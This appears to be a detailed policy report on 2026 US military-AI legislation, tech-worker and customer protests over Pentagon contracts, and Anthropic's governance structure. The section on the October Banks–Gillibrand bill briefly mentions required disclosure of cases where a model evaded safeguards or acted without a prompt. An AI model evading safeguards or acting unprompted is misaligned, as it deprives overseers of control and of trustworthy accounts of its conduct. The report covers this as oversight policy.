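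Reed and Coons had more influence than the others. Reed is the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted their language into the draft that members started from, along with substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, so Democrats did not have to win a vote against the majority to include it. The timing may have helped. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

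Kelly's role is less clear. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits him with adding the central provision. Both accounts could be right, since the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and AI and another on human oversight of the use of force.

The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it even though it included his provision. He objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and to the administration's lack of openness with Congress, particularly about the war with Iran.

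### The Senate committee's framework

Under the committee's main requirement, the Pentagon must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is already the directive's standard. It must also design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The second phrase is weaker than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved each target.

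O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the provision would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive, by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. This overstates the provision's effect if they mean that a person must approve every strike. It is more certain that the Pentagon could rewrite its directive as often as it liked but could not go below the standard in the statute.

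The committee tried to make that standard more specific by listing what a system must do. The tank-hunting drone would remain legal but would have to meet requirements before, during and after use.

The text would write the directive's existing review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. Before the drone enters service, the Pentagon's independent testing office, known as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would also have to make sure that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and is robust enough to keep failures to a minimum. The office could struggle to staff this work, because the Pentagon has cut its proposed budget by two-thirds this year.

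**While the drone is operating**, its operators must be able to supervise it, intervene in or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The drone must give them enough data to follow what it is doing. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a ship's defensive gun, whose crew is nearby, but harder for a drone behind enemy lines, where jamming may cut the radio link needed for supervision. Much of the framework's practical effect depends on how strictly the Pentagon reads the committee's text. A strict reading could rule out weapons whose main attraction is that they work without a link, while a looser one would require only that an operator can call the drone back while the link lasts.

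The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. After an attack, investigators could use these records to learn, for example, that a building was on a strike list because of a ten-year-old database entry. Recording the data is straightforward, but recording the logic is harder for modern AI because a neural network does not choose by rules that a person can simply read, and any explanation it generates for its choices may be wrong.

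The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful part. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of them because they are much more common than crashes and reveal the same faults. If a drone locked on to a school bus and was called back in time, there would be no victims or press coverage, so without a repository other units might never hear of it.

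Finally, systems must comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, all of which already bind the military. A statute would add a domestic legal duty. Congress would have to enforce it mainly through funding and hearings, because a civilian harmed abroad would have great difficulty suing.

#### The ban on nuclear launch

The framework's only categorical ban is on using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three House members (two Democrats and one Republican) sought a similar ban in 2023, without success.

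The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Its text would allow AI to help choose targets in the launch options that others prepare for the president, as long as it did not decide whether to use those options. If the software got a target wrong, the president might have only minutes to notice. But a complete ban on AI in target selection could exclude tools that check for errors or estimate civilian deaths, depending on how broadly lawyers read "selection".

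#### Encouragement to use AI widely

The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association concluded that the Senate Armed Services Committee had largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the association, the bill would also require the creation of a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the committee writes in its own summary that the bill permits one.

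Other sections of the bill deal with AI agents "at scale and speed", alternative models for the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and competition in AI procurement. The committee also asked for assessments of whether AI is weakening the skills of troops and staff. It wanted the military both to use much more AI and to track the effects better. Gillibrand, by contrast, started from the position that the Pentagon should not have most autonomous weapons without permission.

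The weaker surveillance language is a larger concession, because a general promise to protect Americans lets Pentagon lawyers decide what it covers, as OpenAI's contract does. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, July 2026) also says that "important gaps remain" in the protection of civilians.

The framework could, though, strengthen a promise OpenAI has already made. OpenAI's contract limits autonomous weapons only where another rule "requires human control". If Congress required supervision and a means of taking manual control, OpenAI could argue that the law now required human control and that its contract limit therefore applied to many more weapons.

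### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill in June by 44 votes to 12, with only Democrats voting no, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). The full House passed it in July.

The House Armed Services Committee draft had two prominent sections on AI. One would create a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models, a title that fits Hegseth's January strategy. The other concerned updating policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, a task Trump had given the Pentagon a few days earlier. Another section would require the Army to set standards for networked weapons that shoot down small drones autonomously.

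Members proposed smaller additions, mostly requests for reports. In the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments, Ro Khanna asked the Pentagon's AI office to explain how it would gather employees' views while AI systems were being introduced and afterward. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, asked for a report on plans for a defense AI institute.

Sara Jacobs and two colleagues got a program for reporting AI failures into the House bill, and it resembles the Senate committee's incident repository. Negotiators usually find it easier to keep an idea that both chambers have supported in some form, so incident reporting probably had better prospects than the rest of the Senate framework. The Senate bill was also less settled. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could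 compare the bill passed by the full House only with the Senate committee's version.

### The October bill on frontier models

In October Gillibrand tried again with a narrower bill and a Republican partner, Jim Banks of Indiana. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require the Pentagon to collect information from large AI contractors about security and how their models behave, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules.

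The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The four labs' 2025 awards would meet that threshold if "worth" means the most the Pentagon could spend under each deal, but perhaps not if it means the amount spent.

A covered company would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to its models' weights and training, what security measures it uses, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged its data. It would also have to disclose cases where a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. The deadlines for reporting new incidents are the same as in Gillibrand's June bill.

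The two sponsors described the bill's purpose differently. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks stressed foreign adversaries who want to steal American technology. Both can support the bill because it would increase what the companies disclose without limiting what the military does with their models, such as building profiles or fielding drones.

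The Senate committee's June draft already had a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", and Vincent quotes nearly the same words from the October bill. The senators may have wanted another way to pass the proposal in case negotiators dropped it from the NDAA.

Its main weakness is that it depends on companies reporting their own problems to a powerful customer. These reports could help the military avoid failures. But since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a lab has good reason to worry that if it admits a model behaved unpredictably, the Pentagon might use the admission as evidence for designating the lab a supply chain risk. Congress could reduce that fear by limiting the use of such reports against companies that make them in good faith.

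| | Gillibrand's bill, June | Senate committee's draft NDAA, June | Banks–Gillibrand bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, with exceptions; Congress may approve others individually | Allowed, with human judgment, supervision, testing and records | Not covered |
| Domestic surveillance | No AI tracking or profiling of US persons in the country, with exceptions | Less specific protections | Not covered |
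| Nuclear weapons | No AI in choosing targets or carrying out a launch | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Not covered |
| AI companies | Must report incidents within 72 hours or 7 days | Section on insider threat reporting | Must report incidents within 72 hours or 7 days, and certify information every 90 days |

### The negotiated bill of December 8

The compromise text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), named after the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. It is 4,110 pages long because Congress has added many other measures, including bills on the State Department, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests.

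Its opening titles, on procurement and research, mostly promote autonomy. The section on autonomous weapons against small drones has the same heading as in the House committee's draft, so that idea survived. Other sections cover "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships, a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones, and a trial of automated tools to protect the data in AI systems. Another covers the leadership and annual reports of the independent testing office, which the Senate's framework would have relied on heavily. None of the headings in these two titles refers to a limit on the use of AI in force or surveillance.

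Neither chamber had put its main AI provisions in the procurement and research titles, so their absence there is not evidence that negotiators dropped the Senate's rules. The House had put its provisions in Title XV and the Senate committee in Title XVI. The previous year's act has its AI subtitle in Title XV, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Rules on surveillance could also appear in the attached intelligence bill. The procurement and research titles therefore do not show whether the incident repository, the nuclear launch ban and the requirements on human judgment survived. Until the later titles or the negotiators' joint explanatory statement confirm that they did, the June framework counts only as a committee's recommendation.

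It is also unclear whether the bill limits supply chain risk designations or "any lawful use" terms, the two questions that matter most to Anthropic. No heading in the first two titles suggests either limit, but rules on contracts normally belong in Title VIII, on acquisition. The Senate committee's draft had a section there called "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk". That section could require the secretary to justify a designation more fully, or merely require suppliers to hand over more information.

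The bill was not yet law. Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms for debate, planned to take it up on December 9. The Senate wanted to combine it with a stopgap spending measure and other legislation before government funding ran out that Friday, but the House was keeping the spending measure separate. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one in some form. In the meantime, the secretary keeps whatever powers existing procurement laws and the courts have left him.

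## Has pressure from employees, customers and the public changed company decisions?

Pressure from employees and customers has changed at least two important decisions. Google let its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon expire after a staff protest in 2018, and OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon agreement in March 2026, three days after announcing it. Both times the protesters got only part of what they wanted. But in April 2026, Google agreed to classified work that hundreds of its employees had asked it to refuse.

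### Project Maven

Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch, and Project Maven used AI to pick out objects in it. Castelino (2018) wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to Pichai, the chief executive. According to the Software Ethics Casebook, they asked him to cancel the project, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

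About a dozen Google employees resigned in May, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at the company over a business decision. More than a thousand AI researchers signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract.

On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, Common Dreams (2018) reported. Google published its AI principles six days later. The protesters had won substantial concessions in two or three months, though Google did not cancel the contract early, and its principles ruled out weapons but not other military work. The decision is hard to explain without the protest, because Google was turning away a large customer and had little else to gain.

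A smaller protest in 2024 did not have the same result. Two hundred workers at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter dated May 16 urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Less than nine months later, Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons.

### The letters and resignations of 2026

As Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached in late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

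The letter gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on February 27, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the number at almost a thousand. Most signers worked at Google, but Google is also far larger than OpenAI.

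More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Employees of rival labs, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over its deal.

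Google's staff protested again in April, when news leaked that the company was about to sign its own classified agreement. Close to 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai. A DeepMind researcher interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) estimated that the total later reached about a thousand. The signers asked Google to reject all classified work, calling this "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with serious harm. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

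Google signed the agreement anyway. In a memo, it told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and will continue to do so.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who had campaigned inside DeepMind against the deal, left on June 9. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on managing electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had stopped work the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers that month, some of whom had also resigned, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Few employees are known to have resigned over military work, given the size of these companies.

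### Customers and shareholders

OpenAI's customers reacted the day after it announced its deal. On February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the previous day, and one-star reviews in Apple's app store rose 775 percent. These figures are estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, reported in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026).

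Anthropic received some of the benefit. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on February 27 and another 51 percent the next day, when Claude became the most popular US iPhone app. On March 2, Claude's US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also linked the surge to the dispute.

These percentages make the damage to OpenAI look larger than it was. If uninstalls are normally rare, a rise of 295 percent may still mean few people, and Lee did not publish the underlying numbers. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13 percent that Saturday but were only 2 percent below the previous week's level. Its mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also been rising before the break with the Pentagon. It ranked 124th in Apple's store on January 28 and had climbed about a hundred places by February 22, although the last twenty places are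 by far the hardest to gain.

Shareholders have less leverage than customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies that spring, so the public could not buy their shares and put a proposal to a vote. Alphabet, Google's parent, is publicly traded, but its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them about half the votes. Outside investors can raise military work at the annual meeting but have little chance of winning a vote against the founders. Even if they won, most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory.

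### Opinion polls

In most polls, more Americans favour limits on military AI than oppose them, but the size of the lead depends on the question. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, in which 67 percent agreed that tech companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. When respondents then had to choose between letting AI companies restrict uses and requiring them to give the military full access for the sake of national security, 53 percent sided with the companies and 29 percent chose full access.

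Wording mattered even more on surveillance. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 24 percent would let the government use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", and 62 percent would not. But in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45 percent supported the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", and 44 percent opposed it. Quinnipiac's question gives a reason for the surveillance and does not mention that Americans might be the targets. Some of the gap may come from methods, since Quinnipiac telephoned people at random and Morning Consult, which ran the other poll, surveys people online.

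The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) found in one poll that 53 percent of likely voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations. The share was 66 percent when the purpose was to analyse citizens' personal data.

Americans for Responsible Innovation is also an advocacy group, and its press release overstated its poll results. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reported that 75 percent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. It left out that 29 percent agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. At least 4 percent must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because the pollster phrased the one about AI weapons as a yes-or-no question but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".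 The headline also overstates support for limits on surveillance. Three-quarters were concerned about AI surveillance, but 57 percent supported limits on the government's AI surveillance tools when asked about them directly.

The wording of a poll question can also favour one side. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that the Department of War had "blacklisted" Anthropic for refusing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and had signed with a rival instead. It then asked what they thought about AI in war, without mentioning the Pentagon's reasons.

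Party loyalty affects the answers too. In a March poll by YouGov (2026) for The Economist, Democrats backed the companies' right to restrict military use by 64 percent to 10, while Republicans preferred to let the military use the tools as it wants, by 47 percent to 24. When Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute and named both sides, 47 percent of voters agreed with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth, but 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth.

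Republicans had been more sympathetic to the companies in ITIF's poll, where 43 percent of them would let the companies set limits. ITIF's pollster interviewed people two days before Trump attacked Anthropic, so some Republicans may have changed their view afterwards to match his. But ITIF also mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons in its question, which probably raised support for the companies. Most people had no firm view to begin with, since 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

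| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25, 2026; 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Demand Progress | March 6–8, 2026; 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 6–8, 2026; 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses mass surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate, 16% ban the company from US business, 12% require the uses, 31% not sure |
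| YouGov | March 6–9, 2026; Americans | May companies restrict military use, or may the military use the tools as it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
| Change Research | March 8–12, 2026; 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company objects to a military use? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military decides |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 adults | Do you support the military using AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |

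### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI's March 2 revision of its deal is the best evidence that pressure can work quickly. OpenAI made the change on the first working day after a weekend of protest. The new sentences dealt with surveillance and purchased data, which critics had complained about, and people at OpenAI admitted that the original deal had faults.

The change may have had other causes. OpenAI had negotiated hastily and might have had to fix the agreement anyway. The Pentagon also had to agree to the new sentences, and it had good reason to keep OpenAI happy because it had just broken with Anthropic. Without the protest, OpenAI would probably have fixed the wording later and more quietly, if at all.

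It is harder to tell which critics mattered most, because staff and customers objected at the same time and lawyers were also pointing out loopholes. OpenAI had lost few users by March 2, according to Sensor Tower's estimates, but it could not have known then when the losses would stop. Polls could not have influenced the decision much, because all of those in the table except ITIF's came after it.

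Signers of the open letter wanted OpenAI to refuse both mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, but the company changed only its terms on surveillance.

### Google's agreement

Google's staff got almost nothing they asked for. They wanted the company to refuse all classified work, which was more than OpenAI's critics had won, but Google signed an agreement to do such work within days of their letter. The agreement reportedly includes language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That language may be a small concession to staff, or Google's lawyers may have wanted it anyway, but legal experts told Nolan that it does not bind the Pentagon.

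In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he sent to Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign, because Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

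Turner concludes that Dean probably never made the threat, because otherwise the agreement would have contained some binding limits. That assumes the threat would have worked, which nobody knows. Google had strong reasons to sign regardless of what Dean did, because it had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused. Dean left the company in August but has not publicly indicated that the deal was the reason.

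The protests may have delayed the deal, but they did not prevent it. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the court brief its employees had signed added to their worries. Amazon and Microsoft, whose workers had also signed letters, joined the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified work on May 1.

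Anthropic rejected Hegseth's terms two days before Claude reached the top of the app store. Customers were rewarding the company for that decision, so the public campaign did not cause it.

### Why staff won more in 2018

Google had less to lose in 2018 than in 2026. TNW argues that the Maven protest succeeded because the company lived on advertising and could easily give up a few million dollars of Pentagon revenue. By 2026, TNW estimates, the market for classified AI was worth tens of billions. Google still earns most of its money elsewhere, so revenue alone does not fully explain the difference. By then the Pentagon had also shown that it would punish a company for refusing its terms, though it had not punished Google over Maven.

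In 2026, Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so refusing would not have kept frontier models off classified networks. Customers also put less pressure on Google than on OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's deal had drawn less public debate, since its terms looked weaker.

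Fewer employees also protested in April 2026 than over Maven. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, four times the highest estimate for the April 2026 letter, although Google's workforce has roughly doubled since Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position. She added that Google had learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise.

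Secrecy made organising even harder. Turner learned from a group chat on the messaging app Signal, at 11:45 p.m., that Google had signed the deal. The company never announced it internally, and the DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about it. In 2018, by contrast, employees had a named project to oppose and an end date for its contract.

The work has also changed in a way that makes it harder to refuse. An engineer could refuse to work on Maven and do something else at Google. A researcher who improves Gemini improves it for every customer, including the military, and may never learn how the military uses it. That researcher has no obvious military task to refuse, and might have to resign to avoid contributing.

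The 2018 victory at Google was also less lasting than it seemed. The Maven program continued without Google, and although the company stayed wary of defense work for some years, it dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

Staff have had more success in changing their own terms of employment. After DeepMind employees objected to a clause that banned them for life from criticising the company, Google said in November that it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The clause matters for military work because former employees are among the few people who can describe how Google made its decisions.

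Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that some DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign for union recognition in May, after the Pentagon deal. Talks with the company failed, and on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

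*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers of the union drive at Google DeepMind want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. The vote on union recognition had not taken place as of December 1. Winning it would not give them that right, because when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Any talks about military work would need Google's agreement.

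## How have the companies changed the way they decide on military work?

Senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear to have made the main decisions on military work in 2026. Outside trustees elect most of Anthropic's board but have no vote on contracts. The companies have changed where they put their limits on military use more than who sets them. OpenAI and Google now depend heavily on contract terms and software settings that the public cannot inspect.

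### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, dealt with the Pentagon himself. He proposed the guardrails, negotiated with Michael for three months and announced the refusal in a statement under his own name. According to The Decoder, Anthropic offered during the talks to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted the Pentagon to commit legally not to use unclassified data about Americans from commercial sources. The Pentagon refused. The offer suggests that Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was purchased data, where legal protection is weakest.

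OpenAI's usage policy requires the company's "review and approval" for national security work, a phrase that does not identify the reviewer. In its February announcement, OpenAI said it had at first stayed out of classified contracts because it did not feel its safeguards were ready. Someone must later have judged them ready, but the announcement did not name that person or describe a test. Altman publicly defended the deal.

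Altman also told employees that decisions about particular military operations were not theirs to make. In a partial transcript of a staff meeting, obtained by CNBC and quoted by the technology policy blog Techdirt, he imagined an employee who approved of the strikes on Iran but not the Venezuelan raid, and said, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt found this more troubling than the loopholes in the contract, because it left Hegseth to decide how the military used the technology. Altman's position is still coherent, since a company can decide whether to sell and on what terms without judging each operation. But it means that OpenAI has to make most of its decisions before it signs, and it negotiated this agreement in a few days.

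OpenAI's board could in principle overrule its chief executive, Sam Altman, but it failed when it tried to remove him in 2023. It dismissed him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. The dispute was not about military work, but it suggests that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive may be of little use if staff and investors take his side.

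At Google, even fairly senior managers evidently could not veto the Pentagon deal. Turner's proposal for limits on it stalled with senior policy staff, and the agreement went ahead despite the April letter, whose signers included directors and vice presidents.

Loose public wording gives executives more room to decide which military work to accept. The Decoder, drawing on Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, reports that usage terms are vague on purpose to preserve flexibility for company leaders. A rule against "weapons" clearly covers a customer who wants to build a missile, but a rule that requires "appropriate" judgment lets an executive approve one targeting system and reject another without changing the policy.

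### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has the most elaborate outside check of the three companies. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, a stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

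These duties leave the board a lot of freedom on military contracts. A director could reject a surveillance contract because it would harm Americans, or accept one because it might prevent an attack. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone the military wrongly profiled using Claude could not sue on that basis.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its purpose. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of stock, one of five classes that Anthropic set out in the filing. The table also draws on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

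| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
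| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust's share carries no vote on any other stockholder matter. If the trustees disliked a Pentagon contract, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This requirement might cover handing a model's weights to a government, but probably not an ordinary contract for access.

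The trust's majority can also disappear. Anthropic promises it a majority of the "authorized" directors, which counts empty seats. In early October 2026 the board had seven seats, according to loops. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors whom the trust had elected:

- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix
- Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis
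- Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term

Shareholders had elected the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive ordinarily breaks a tie, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over a Pentagon offer that summer. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

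It is also uncertain how far the trust could resist the founders. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Loops complained in early October that Anthropic had not published the trust's governing agreement or a voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

#### The trustees

In late October, Anthropic's trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Two of the four had joined in the previous few months. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, noted at the time that critics still questioned the trust's structure. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, shortly before a share sale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*,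 expected the sale to put growing pressure on the arrangement. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, leads a global health charity.

Half of the sitting trustees therefore have experience inside the national security world. *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, treats Fontaine's appointment as a sign that Anthropic and the security establishment are merging. The article is a fair reminder that the trustees' independence from Anthropic's profits does not make them independent of the government's outlook. But Fontaine was already a trustee in February, when Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, so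 his presence did not make the company compliant. A trustee who understands procurement may also be better at recognizing when a limit can't be enforced.

Mowshowitz instead complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke would know whether a company was managing its risks responsibly, but other people would have to judge whether Claude can reliably tell a tank from a bus.

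### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, but public shareholders have almost no say in the company. The co-founders' single Class F share outvotes everyone else on most matters, and Anthropic told investors that Class A holders generally could not affect the result "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.

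Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the arrangement was meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Under the arrangement, an investor who wants Anthropic to drop its limits and win back Pentagon work has as little influence as one who wants it to give up military work. Amazon and Google, which have classified-network agreements of their own, hold mainly non-voting shares.

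The arrangement ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in their joint company for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the directors, and ordinary shareholders would have real votes on the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as a plan for control long after the leaders depart. A future board could then reconsider the two limits under quite different pressures.

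#### The Pentagon dispute as a business risk

In the filing, Anthropic also had to tell investors what might go wrong. Press reports on a draft prospectus appeared at the start of October, and Anthropic made the document public on October 26. The document named Trump's February order and the supply chain risk designation as events that could cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the dispute could harm its reputation whatever the courts decide. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A bank, for instance, might ask for the right to cancel if the government extended its ban.

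Anthropic is also worried about agencies other than the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and warned that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in decisions about government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

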